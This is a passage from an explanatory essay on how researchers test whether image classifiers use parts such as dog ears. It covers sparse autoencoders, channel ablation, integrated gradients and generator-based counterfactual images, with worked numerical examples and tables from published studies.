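Recent studies that apply these methods to dog images mostly examine transformers, and the networks they examine are not breed classifiers. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2's activations for photographs of ten randomly chosen ImageNet dog breeds. DINOv2 is a general-purpose vision transformer that learned from photographs without labels. To test the features, the team trained a linear classifier, or probe, to identify the breed from the active features, then measured its accuracy on new photographs.

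They compared ordinary activations with another quantity, the centroid. For a chosen stretch of the network with output $g$, the centroid has one entry per input:

$$\mu_c = \sum_o \frac{\partial g_o}{\partial a_c}$$

This is the rate at which the sum of all the outputs would rise if input $c$ rose. Two patches have similar centroids if the network processes them similarly. Features learned from centroids gave more accurate breed labels than features learned from activations. In the example Walker's team shows, both kinds of features retrieved other dogs of the same breed, but only the centroid features consistently retrieved dogs with the same head position. The features therefore carry information about breed and possibly pose. The study did not test whether any feature detects a part, such as an ear.

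*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) describes a part-like feature in Qwen2.5-VL, a transformer that takes both images and text. The feature responds to dogs with their tongues out in photographs, with the tongue as the active region, and to mentions of this in text. Another feature responds to the faces of pugs. Two other AI models named the features. One described the active image regions, and the other summarized the descriptions.

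The pug feature also responds to the word "umpire". A fourth dog feature responds to written descriptions of Pomeranians, but in images it responds to city skylines with text in them. A user who looked only at the photographs would think the pug feature detected only pugs and would not see that the other feature had anything to do with dogs. Such mismatches are common in this model. In each of the four layers that the team examined, the image and text summaries agreed for at most 37% of the features that respond to both.

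Liao and colleagues added penalties that encourage each feature to cover one coherent region of a photograph. In layer 15, this raised the average overlap between features and their best-matching regions from 0.516 to 0.594. But the regions came from the model's own attention patterns and the positions of the patches, and training used the same kind of region. The increase shows that the penalties had the intended effect, but a match with parts people have outlined would be stronger evidence that the features detect parts. The dog examples also don't test whether the tongue or pug feature affects which breed the model predicts.

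The most detailed results for breeds come from *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), whose method also uses DINOv2. It learns 1,024 concepts without class or part labels, selects at most 16 of them for each photograph, and assigns every position in the photograph to exactly one of those selected. Because the same part can look different on different dogs, the method also records a code for the appearance of each selected concept. A small transformer then predicts DINOv2's summary of the whole photograph using only the concepts, their positions and the appearance codes.

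The table shows the results on Stanford Dogs. The linear probe is again a simple classifier trained on breed labels. The last column gives the accuracy of predicting the most common breed among the 20 most similar training photographs.

| Representation | Linear probe (%) | Nearest neighbours (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| DINOv2's own summary | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| DisParQ | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| ProtoQuant, before training on classes | 82.2 | 66.9 |
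| MSAE, a sparse autoencoder | 79.4 | 55.2 |
| PIP-Net, before training on classes | 77.8 | 69.1 |
| PatchSAE, a sparse autoencoder | 77.6 | 53.5 |
| TopK SAE, a sparse autoencoder | 61.3 | 41.1 |
| CFM, which uses a different network | 56.0 | 52.5 |

Describing a photograph in terms of 16 regions evidently preserves almost everything DINOv2 encodes about breed. The comparison with the autoencoders is less informative, because the methods rebuild different things. DisParQ learns to reproduce DINOv2's summary of the photograph, whereas the autoencoders rebuild activations at separate positions, which the team then averages. On PartImageNet, a collection with labelled parts, averaging the original activations gives 85.7% and 79.3% on the same two tests. MSAE gets 85.6% and 79.5%, so it preserves the information in that average. At least part of DisParQ's advantage on dogs may therefore come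 from having a better target to reproduce.

The accuracies also don't show that the regions are parts, since Stanford Dogs has no part labels to compare them with. On PartImageNet, DisParQ ranked first among methods trained without labels on seven of ten measures. In a study using photographs of birds, cars and PartImageNet objects, 120 people matched DisParQ's concepts to the correct region of a new photograph 69% of the time, compared with 60% for PIP-Net, 53% for CFM and 25% for guessing.

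DisParQ's linear probe also depends on the appearance codes, and its accuracy falls by 12.2 points without them. A concept for "ear" would need its code to distinguish hanging ears from upright ones. The concept may therefore be recognisable even though the information that separates the breeds is in a code that nobody has named.

Pardyl and colleagues can also remove one concept from the description, run the small transformer again and measure how far the predicted class's score falls. In their examples, among the concepts whose removal lowers the score, the four with the largest effects account for 56% to 100% of the summed drops. This tests what the small transformer and the probe depend on. DINOv2 never used the 16 concepts, and another classifier built on it might depend on something else.

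### Features with little effect on the decision

A feature learned only by rebuilding activations may have little effect on the class score, like the six groups in the Labrador image. Walker's team state a version of this problem as a lemma about networks that replace negative values with zero. For two kinds of input to affect such a network differently, some weighted sum must separate their activations at some layer. Separable activations don't guarantee a different effect, because a later layer can map both kinds to the same output.

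They also demonstrated the problem in a small convolutional network that classified pictures of clothing. They gave each picture one of ten colours and varied how closely colour was related to the type of clothing. When the colours were random, and therefore useless for the task, a linear probe could still read them from the activations. The same kind of probe did much worse with the centroids, but it improved as colour became more useful. This supports Walker's argument that centroids reflect what the later layers use. Centroids can still miss features, however, because the formula adds up all the outputs. An activation that raises one class score and lowers another by the same amount contributes zero, even though it may decide between two breeds.

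In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested how individual features affect a decision. This study is closer to the Labrador case than the DINOv2 studies are, because it examines a convolutional classifier that has to separate similar classes. Sharma retrained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a network first trained on ImageNet, to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. A sparse autoencoder then learned 8,192 features from the 768 channels of the last convolutional stage. On test photographs, its reconstructions captured 99.8% of the variance in the original activations.

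From the 100 features with the strongest top responses, Sharma picked eight that looked like parts or recognisable structures, but none matched its part or structure perfectly. The feature for flap track fairings, the streamlined covers under a wing, also responded to other areas of the fuselage. One landing-gear feature sometimes responded to engines, and all of its 50 strongest responses were to Boeing 737s. Another responded to landing gear together with nearby parts of the fuselage and engine, and only on the Dash 8. These last two may represent landing gear on one type of aircraft, in its usual surroundings, rather than landing gear in general.

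For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches with the strongest responses. Sharma then either blurred the photograph, at the patch or across a three-by-three block of patches around it, or set the feature's activation to zero, at that patch or across the whole image. The table gives averages over the eight features.

| Change | Fall in the correct class's score | Changed labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blur the patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
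| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the surrounding block | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random block | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

Blurring the block lowered the score about 46 times as much as removing the feature from the whole image. The two tests can even rank the features in opposite orders. Blurring the region around the fairings changed the label in 54% of cases, the highest of the eight, but suppressing the fairing feature everywhere lowered the score by only 0.012, the smallest effect. Someone who cited the fairings as an explanation because they lie in an important region would have identified the right region but a feature that had little effect on the score.

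Several things probably contribute to the gap. A blurred block covers up to nine of the 49 positions and removes everything in it, including nearby parts and the outline of the aircraft. The random blocks may also contain more sky, which would exaggerate the effect of the chosen regions. Suppressing a feature at one position was bound to have a small effect, because the network averages the last stage over all 49. The evidence for a part may also be spread over several features, as Sharma suggests, in which case removing them together would lower the score more than these single removals imply. The selected features did have a measurable effect compared with random ones, but the result shows that none of the eight decides the label alone.

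### Whether another training run finds the same features

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, so two runs on identical activations can end with different features. To compare them, researchers take each feature $d_i$ from one run and look for the most similar feature $d'_j$ in the other:

$$s_i = \max_j \; \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

A value near 1 means that the second run found nearly the same feature.

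Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *Archetypal SAE* that autoencoders for vision models learned sharply different features from similar training data. They obtained more stable features by requiring each one to be a weighted average of real activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a large autoencoder twice on a language model, changing only the random starting point, and found that about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. That figure may not carry over to image classifiers, but given this result, finding a feature in a single run is weak evidence that it belongs to the network rather than to the autoencoder.

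Walker and colleagues made a related comparison, but between two networks, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, rather than two runs on one network. Many of the features learned from DINOv2's activations had a best match of only about 0.4 in DINOv3, while features learned from centroids matched much better. The low matches could mean that the networks arrange the same information differently. The centroid features could match better partly because they all point in roughly similar directions.

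The earlier two-channel example shows why instability matters for an explanation. Suppose one run learns only "ear" and "fur", and another learns only "head". Both rebuild the activations $(3, 4)$ exactly. If the Labrador score is twice the first channel, suppressing "ear" in the first run lowers the score by 6 points, and suppressing "fur" doesn't change it. Suppressing "head" in the second run also lowers it by 6 points. Both tests are correct about the features they suppress, but one explanation attributes the score to an ear and the other to a head. The best match for "head" in the first run is "fur", at 0.8, even though "fur" has no effect on the score.

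A researcher can reduce this risk by training several autoencoders and keeping only the features that recur, or by checking that different sets of features point to the same part of the photograph. The researcher still needs to test each feature's effect on the class score, because a feature can recur in every run without affecting the score.

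## What happens when channels are removed

Ablation shows something that a channel's activation can't, namely whether a class score depends on the channel. If a researcher sets the activation $a_c$ to zero at every position, the score for class $k$ falls by

$$\Delta_c(k) = z_k(a) - z_k(a \text{ with } a_c = 0)$$

A positive value means the channel was raising the score. Unlike activation times gradient, this calculation uses no linear approximation, but it can still mislead when two channels carry the same information.

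### Two ear channels that cover for each other

Suppose channels $a$ and $b$ both respond to floppy ears, both equal 1 on a photograph of a Labrador, and the Labrador score is

$$z = 4 \min(1,\; a + b)$$

The sum is 2, above the cut-off of 1, so a small change in either channel has no effect on the score and both gradients are zero. Removing either $a$ or $b$ leaves a sum of 1, and the score stays at 4. Removing both lowers the score to 0. A researcher who tested the channels one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the whole score depends on the pair.

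Integrated gradients avoids this mistake by following the score all the way from a baseline to the actual activations. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the method for pixels, but it also works for channels. With baseline activations $a'$, the contribution of channel $c$ is

$$\text{IG}_c = (a_c - a'_c) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z\big(a' + t\,(a - a')\big)}{\partial a_c}\, dt$$

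Both ear channels equal $t$ at point $t$ on the path from a baseline of zero, so their sum is $2t$. The gradient for each channel is 4 until $t$ reaches one half and 0 after that. It averages 2 over the path, so each channel gets a credit of 2.

The two credits add up to 4, the full difference between the score and its value at the baseline. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness:

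$$\sum_c \text{IG}_c = z(a) - z(a')$$

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it between channels. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a score that equals the smaller of two activations. If an ear channel equals 1 and a coat channel equals 3, the score is 1, and removing either channel lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients gives the ear channel all the credit because its activation is smaller at every point on the path. Another method, the Shapley value, adds the channels in every order and averages how much each one raises the score, which gives each channel half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

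| Measure | Ear channel $a$ | Ear channel $b$ | Ear (1) | Coat (3) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Removing that channel alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score to be explained | 4 | (shared) | 1 | (shared) |

Adding up the effects of removing two channels one at a time underestimates their joint effect when either can replace the other, and overestimates it when the score needs both. Sundararajan's team argued that the straight path used by integrated gradients is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Their paper offers new sets of conditions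 that only integrated gradients satisfies.

The damage from an ablation also depends partly on the baseline, the value that replaces a channel's output. If the two ear channels average 0.5 over all photographs and a researcher replaces them with this average instead of zero, their sum is still 1 and the score is still 4. Neither joint removal nor integrated gradients would then find any effect. In real networks, the average can also do more harm than zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing numbers of channels from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy fell faster when they substituted averages than when they substituted zeros. This may be because a channel that is usually inactive rarely takes its average value, so the later layers receive unusual input.

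### Twenty channels for a ski resort

Removing a single channel may have little effect if other channels compensate for its loss, so removing channels in sets is more informative. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed channels from the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The layer has 512 channels. For each class, they removed one channel at a time, without retraining the network, and ranked the channels by how much accuracy for that class fell on the training photographs. They then removed sets of channels and measured accuracy on new photographs.

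The accuracy for one class measures how well the network separates that class from all the others, with equal weight given to images in the class and images outside it. A network that labeled every image "ski resort" would score 50% for that class, and so would one that never used the label. The measure therefore includes false positives, which the test of the crocodile circuit did not count.

| Channels removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
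|---|---:|---:|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing just these lowered accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. Averaged across classes, removing a class's top 20 channels left its accuracy at 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

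If two channels can each compensate for the other's removal, both would rank low here, because removing either one alone has little effect, and both would probably be among the 492. Removing those 492 together lowered accuracy on "ski resort" by less than four points, so the top 20 can maintain most of that accuracy without any such pairs. This result is much stronger than a ranking based on single removals alone.

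Bau and colleagues also used their Network Dissection method to compare each channel's importance with how well it overlaps a named concept. Channels that were among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than channels that were important to one class or none. This is some evidence for part detectors, since a floppy-ear channel would help identify many breeds.

The ski resort result doesn't show how the network tells dog breeds apart. Snow can distinguish a ski resort from a bedroom, but Labradors and golden retrievers have all the same parts. The ski resort test also pools the other 364 classes, most of which look nothing like a ski resort, so the equivalent test for a Labrador would mostly measure whether the network can tell it from ships and clocks.

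Bau's team also attacked the classifier by changing photographs too slightly for people to notice. In one example, the attack made the network label a ski resort as a bedroom. The channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, and those for beds, heads and sofas responded more, although the photograph contained no beds or sofas. Across 1,000 attacked photographs, the channels that changed most were the ones that ablation had identified as important to the original class or the new one.

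### The dispute over selective channels

Two years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had reached almost the opposite conclusion. They asked whether the channels that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network needs. They measured class selectivity with what Gale's team called CCMAS, which is the difference between a channel's average activation for its top class and its average for all the others, divided by the sum of the two averages. They then removed each channel and measured how much the network's error grew over all classes combined.

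In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing more selective channels tended to do less damage, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and damage. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels was no more damaging than removing others. Both results are evidence against the idea that selective channels matter most to a network. Morcos's team suggested that highly selective channels may even harm a network, and warned that optimizing images to excite single channels "may be misleading". The name "floppy ear" in the Labrador case came from this kind of image.

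They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as ears. But an ear detector could also count as class-selective. Suppose a channel has an average activation of 1 for each of 40 floppy-eared breeds and 0 for the other 960 ImageNet classes. If we take one of the 40 as the top class, the remaining classes average 39/999, or about 0.04, and the selectivity is 0.92. So the fact that many breeds share floppy ears is not a reason to dismiss the warning.

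Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the measurements but objected to averaging the damage over all classes. They removed a channel that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points, so an average can't reveal specialized channels. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

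In one of their examples, they removed a channel that responds to wheels from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and the three classes that lost the most accuracy all had wheels as an important part. Similarly, a floppy-ear channel might be vital for recognizing a few breeds and irrelevant to the rest of ImageNet.

Picking out the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage somewhat. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so a single changed answer moves a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points, and the largest of 1,000 such changes will look substantial even if they are random. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random mixtures of channels. This damaged the worst-hit classes less than removing single channels did, so chance alone doesn't explain the specialization.

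They also found that a channel's selectivity does predict damage to the worst-hit class. Removing more selective channels tended to cause larger losses there. The same was true, though less strongly, of channels that matched a labelled concept well. The team then trained a simple classifier to predict which scene class would suffer most, using only a channel's overlap with 1,198 concepts. It was right for about 39% of the channels in two networks it hadn't seen, far better than guessing among 365 classes. The concepts a channel responds to therefore partly predict which class depends on it most.

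Zhou's team removed channels one after another to see how they work together, each time choosing the channel whose loss would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Removing five channels lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while random removals made almost no difference. The team measured the damage again after each removal, so the procedure can find a channel that becomes important only once its backup is gone. It wouldn't find the two ear channels in the example above, because removing either one alone does too little damage for it to be chosen first.

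How much channels duplicate each other depends partly on training. Dropout switches off random channels during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Morcos's team point out that a network could withstand dropout by copying information into several channels. When Zhou's team added dropout to the last convolutional layer, removing a single channel did much less damage to the worst-hit classes, and fewer channels matched a concept. If removing an ear channel has little effect, the reason could therefore be the training technique as much as how important ears are.

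Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, set ablation aside because of this problem. Removing a channel shows what happens to a network that learned to work with it, but not whether the network needed to learn it. They trained new networks with an extra term in the objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\, \mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's channels. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a ResNet18 trained in the usual way had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Lowering the selectivity to 0.22 raised the accuracy to 53.6%. The gain had disappeared by the time selectivity reached 0.12, and accuracy dropped when selectivity went below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest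 setting tested, and a high setting reduced it to about 25%.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the networks had kept the same detectors but spread each one over several channels. They searched for the most selective weighted sums of channels and found that these had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective as before. In those two layers, training against selective channels may have moved some of the selectivity into combinations of channels.

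These experiments show that a network can classify well without very selective channels, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. A network trained without floppy-ear channels might use coat texture and do just as well, while GoogLeNet might still use its floppy-ear channels to recognise the puppy. Zhou's measurements of the damage to each class are better evidence of how an existing network makes its decisions. Leavitt and Morcos's results are a good reason not to assume that every accurate classifier contains ear detectors. Selectivity may also matter more early in training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it helps networks learn during the first rounds.

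Some researchers still average the effect of removing a neuron over all classes. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removes one neuron at a time and ranks the neurons by how much the network's accuracy on a test set falls. This method would have missed the bed channel.

### Choosing channels by contribution

Testing every set of channels is impossible, so researchers have to choose which ones to remove. A channel's activation is a poor guide if later layers ignore the channel or use it as evidence against the class. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead use each channel's contribution to the top class score. Their method, CODEC, applies integrated gradients to the channels of a ResNet-50 and sums the results over all positions to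 give one number per channel for each photograph. They calculated these contributions for all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

Contributions were sparser than activations at every depth, meaning a few channels accounted for more of the total. Contributions also became sparser towards the output. Many channels that respond to a photograph apparently have little effect on its label. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others, while in later layers each channel's contributions were more consistently of one sign.

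CODEC then trains a sparse autoencoder on the contributions. Melander and colleagues call its features modes, and each mode is a group of channels that tend to affect the output together. For comparison, they trained another autoencoder on the activations. For each class, they took the mode most closely correlated with it and either removed the mode's main channels or kept only those. In both tests, modes based on contributions better identified the channels that matter for a class. They also made it possible to destroy the network's accuracy on a class by removing fewer channels. For the black widow spider, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy while leaving accuracy on other classes largely intact.

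Some of this advantage is built into the comparison. Integrated gradients estimates how much the score would fall on the way to a baseline, which is close to what ablation measures, while an activation doesn't measure a channel's effect on the output. The result still confirms that the estimates agree with what happens when the channels are removed, a check missing from the Labrador case. An earlier paper, *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), similarly compared a measure called conductance with the fall in the class score after removing single filters.

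The method can still divide credit unevenly between channels that duplicate each other. One version that Melander's team describe follows a straight path from a baseline image to the photograph, and the channels don't necessarily rise together along it. If ear channel $a$ reached 1 before $b$ began to respond, $a$ would get all 4 points and $b$ none, even though both affect the score in the same way. Someone ranking channels by contribution would then have reason to remove only $a$, which would leave the score unchanged.

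Activation was an even worse guide to a channel's effect in a vision transformer. When Melander's team removed the channels most active for a class in the deeper half of the network, this hurt classification of a randomly chosen other class more than of the class itself. They suggest that some of these channels represent a class but make the network less likely to choose it, much like inhibitory neurons in the visual system. Citing such a channel as the reason for the label would get its effect backwards.

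The comparison class also limits what the ResNet-50 tests show. Melander's team checked for side effects on a randomly chosen class, which for a Labrador would be another retriever-like breed only about 1% of the time. Their test on dogs treated all the breeds as one group. Removing the channels associated with dogs from the later layers left the network unable to classify dog images but largely unaffected on other classes, while keeping only those channels had the opposite effect. The channels for recognising dogs are evidently separable from the rest, but the team did not test named dog parts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network relied on ears, snouts or fur.

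CODEC can also calculate contributions to the difference between the two highest class scores, which matters when the two classes are similar breeds. Melander's team found these contributions about as sparse as the ordinary ones, which suggests relatively few channels might determine the result in such close cases.

### The missing test on dog breeds

No published study appears to have removed a classifier's ear or snout channels and measured how well it still tells dog breeds apart. The closest is *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), which uses ImageWoof, a set of ten ImageNet classes that includes the beagle, the golden retriever and the dingo. In that study, removing learned combinations of channels made the predictions random. A result like this was to be expected, because the study removes the smallest number of combinations that will destroy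 the predictions. It also doesn't identify the combinations as ears or snouts.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 mostly uses the nose, eyes and ears to tell Alaskan malamutes from Siberian huskies. It also finds grass and the tops of human heads among the features that best separate the two breeds. The paper tests the network by pasting a person into a photograph, but it doesn't remove any ear channels, so it doesn't measure how much the choice of breed depends on them.

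The experiment on the Labrador photograph would be fairly simple. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear channels in mixed4d, and some may compensate for the loss of another, so a researcher would have to remove them both individually and together. Removing equally active channels with other labels would show how much of the damage comes from losing any strong signal. The researcher would then compare the drop in the Labrador score with those for beagles, golden retrievers and huskies, and repeat the measurement on many photographs.

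## What happens when ears, fur or background change in the image

When two ear channels duplicate each other, removing just one may leave the class score unchanged. Editing the ear in the photograph avoids this problem because the edit affects every channel that responds to ears. But an edited image can't show which of those channels changed the score. It is also hard to alter an ear without altering anything else about the dog, which is the main reason to doubt the results of such experiments.

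### Redrawing a dog one unit at a time

*Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) reports the closest test on dog breeds. It examines how a picture of a dog would change if one of the 2,048 units just before a ResNet-50's class scores had a higher or lower value. The test uses StyleGAN-XL, an image generator that can draw every ImageNet class and that turns a list of numbers, the style code, into a picture.

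The team generated 5,000 pictures for each of several classes, all of which ResNet-50 classified correctly, and recorded each picture's style code $w$ and its units $u$. They then fitted a linear map that predicts the code from the units:

$$\tilde w = A u + b$$

Raising unit $j$ by $\delta$ moves the predicted code by $\delta$ times the $j$-th column of $A$. The generator then generates a dog image from the new code, and ResNet-50 classifies it.

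To check the map, Wehrheim's team generated a picture from a code, measured the units' responses to it, and used those responses to generate a second picture. The second picture resembled the first more closely than a randomly selected one did. This is a lenient test, since a second picture with the same breed and pose but slightly different ears would also pass.

There were too many altered dog images to inspect by eye, so the team automated the measurements. For some of the classes, they labelled regions such as ears, snout, eyes and legs by hand on five pictures per class. They then trained a small network to mark nine such regions on any generated picture. The program measures each region's area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle. The team varied every unit on 100 pictures per breed and took the median change in each region.

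They then calculated how far each unit's effect was concentrated in one region:

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{k} - 1}$$

Here $x$ lists the changes in the $k = 9$ regions, $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of their sizes, and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 if only one region changes and 0 if all nine change equally. A unit that changed the ears by 4, the snout by 3 and nothing else would score $(3 - 7/5)/2 = 0.8$, so only scores very close to 1 indicate a single part.

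Only a few units scored high, and their number varied with the breed. They included units that mainly lengthened the legs, enlarged the eyes or lengthened the ears. When the team arranged all the units by the changes they caused, those for ears, snouts and heads overlapped, while those for legs and bodies stayed apart. A unit that alters the ears therefore often alters the rest of the head too.

### Units that change the breed

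Wehrheim's team also recorded how varying a unit changed the probability of the original breed. They compared five breeds (the Chihuahua, pug, Weimaraner, schnauzer and Border collie) and counted a unit as relevant to a breed if it shifted the probability by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to only one breed, and a few to several. The most widely shared unit had a strong effect on every breed except the Border collie, and varying it could even change the predicted breed. The team mention coat colour and snout length as examples of features that such units change. They found units that mainly lengthen ears and units that shift the probability of a breed, but their examples don't establish that any one unit does both.

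No single unit passed the threshold for the Border collie. The evidence for that breed may be spread over many units, but the result could also come from measuring probabilities instead of scores. With only two classes, losing 2 points of score lowers the probability from 99.8% to 98.2% if the breed led by 6 points, but from 88.1% to 50% if it led by 2. If the generator draws Border collies that are unusually easy to recognise, a unit could matter as much to them as to pugs and still fall short of the 0.15 threshold.

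The shift in probability also doesn't isolate the unit's effect. The team classified a newly drawn picture, in which any of the 2,048 units may have changed, rather than changing the one unit inside ResNet-50, where its effect would follow directly from its weights. A unit with a weight of zero for "pug" could pass the threshold if the map connects it to longer ears and other units respond to those ears. The experiment therefore tests how changes in the picture affect the label, and tests the unit only through the map.

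The generator causes a similar difficulty. Suppose long ears and long snouts nearly always occur together in the dogs it produces, and moving the style code in one direction lengthens both. A unit that responds only to ears would then appear to control snouts too, and the longer snout might have changed the label. The overlap between ears, snouts and heads could come partly from the classifier and partly from the generator, and these measurements can't separate the two. The units also rise and fall together in real photographs, so changing one while holding the rest fixed may make the generator produce a dog that no photograph would show.

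Wehrheim and colleagues used only generated pictures and acknowledge that generators don't yet capture the full variety of real ones. They assume that classifiers also use many of the features a generator can draw. That assumption is plausible for ears, but if a classifier relies on a detail in real photographs that the generator draws badly or not at all, this experiment would not detect it.

### From a pug to a Chihuahua

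The same study also changed many units at once to produce counterfactual images, which are images altered as little as possible so that the classifier gives a different label. To turn a dog of breed $o$ into breed $t$, the program looks for a change $\Delta u$ in the units that minimizes

$$-z_t(u + \Delta u) + 0.6\, z_o(u + \Delta u) - 10 \cos\big(\tilde w(u),\, \tilde w(u + \Delta u)\big)$$

The first two terms raise the score of the new breed and lower the score of the old one. The third keeps the new style code similar to the old, so the picture still shows much the same dog.

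As an image of a pug changed into one of a Chihuahua, the area of the ears grew continuously, while brightness levelled off after the classifier's label changed. As an image of a Border collie changed into one of a Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became lighter around the point where the label changed. The images just before and after that point look almost identical, although the probability jumps.

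The growth of the ears is weaker evidence than it seems. Pugs have small folded ears and Chihuahuas have large upright ones, so any path that ends in a convincing Chihuahua has to enlarge the ears, even if the classifier ignores them. The formula can also change units that don't distinguish the breeds. The first two terms push a unit in proportion to its weight for the new breed minus 0.6 times its weight for the old one. A unit with a weight of 1 for both breeds gets a push of 0.4, although raising it adds the same amount to both scores. If raising that unit enlarged the ears, they would grow along the path without helping to change the label.

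A more direct test would be to follow the same path while keeping the ears at pug size, and check whether the label still changes at the same point. The opposite test would be to enlarge only the original pug's ears. Both require a generator that can change the ears separately from the rest of the head.

### Folded ears in a cat-and-dog classifier

In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) tried to obtain separate controls of this kind by training the generator together with the classifier's output. Their method, StylEx, has an encoder that turns a real photograph into a code and a generator that redraws the photograph from that code. Training penalizes the generator if the classifier responds differently to the redrawn picture than to the original. The penalty matters when the relevant details are small. Without it, a generator trained on photographs of retinas drew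 only healthy retinas.

To find useful controls, a program moves each of the generator's style settings up and down on many images and measures the average change in the class score. It keeps the setting with the largest effect, sets aside the images on which that setting has a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. It discards any setting that raises the class score whether the program moves it up or down. The team calls the settings that the program keeps "attributes."

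*Introducing StylEx* (Lang and Mosseri, 2022) describes three of the attributes for one of several classifiers, a MobileNet (a small convolutional network) that distinguished cats from dogs. Folded ears come first on the list, an open mouth fourth and slit-like pupils fifth. Unfolding a dog's ears, closing its mouth or narrowing its pupils thus makes the classifier lean towards "cat".

These changes alone rarely flipped the label. Changing up to ten attributes flipped it for only 25.0% of 1,000 randomly chosen images, and flipping 94% took 40 attributes. The team attributes this to the large visual differences between cats and dogs. With a classifier for species of wild cat, changing ten attributes flipped 66.7%. Dog breeds also resemble one another more than cats resemble dogs, so changing a few attributes might change the predicted breed, although the team didn't test this.

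People could tell the attributes apart. In one test, participants saw two animations of the same attribute and chose which of two other animations also showed it. They were right 93% of the time for cats and dogs, compared with 65% for attributes from an earlier method and 50% for guessing. Other participants described each attribute in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx attributes in the face and cat-and-dog classifiers, the descriptions shared a word.

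Even when people agree on a name for an attribute, the change they named may not be what moved the classifier. If an attribute folded the ears and also slightly altered the fur around them, everyone might write "ears" even if the fur had the larger effect. StylEx makes this harder to rule out because its generator learns to reproduce the classifier's response and could do so partly through details too faint for people to notice. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier responds to edits that fold the ears, but not that such an edit would separate two floppy-eared breeds.

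### Counterfactual images from diffusion models

Many newer methods use diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The classifier's gradient can steer this process towards another label. Applying the gradient directly to the pixels tends to produce changes too slight for people to notice, as in the attack that made a network label a ski resort as a bedroom. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes ACE, a method that reduces this problem by passing the gradient through a cycle of adding and removing noise.

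In an example from the same paper, a classifier changes its answer from "blond" to "non-blond" when an edit darkens the person's hair, but also when an edit adds a beard, presumably because few of the blond people in the training photographs had beards. Several counterfactual images can therefore produce the same change of label, and a researcher who saw only the darker hair would miss the effect of the beard. Likewise, if raising a Labrador's ears changes the classifier's answer to "husky", changing only its coat might do the same.

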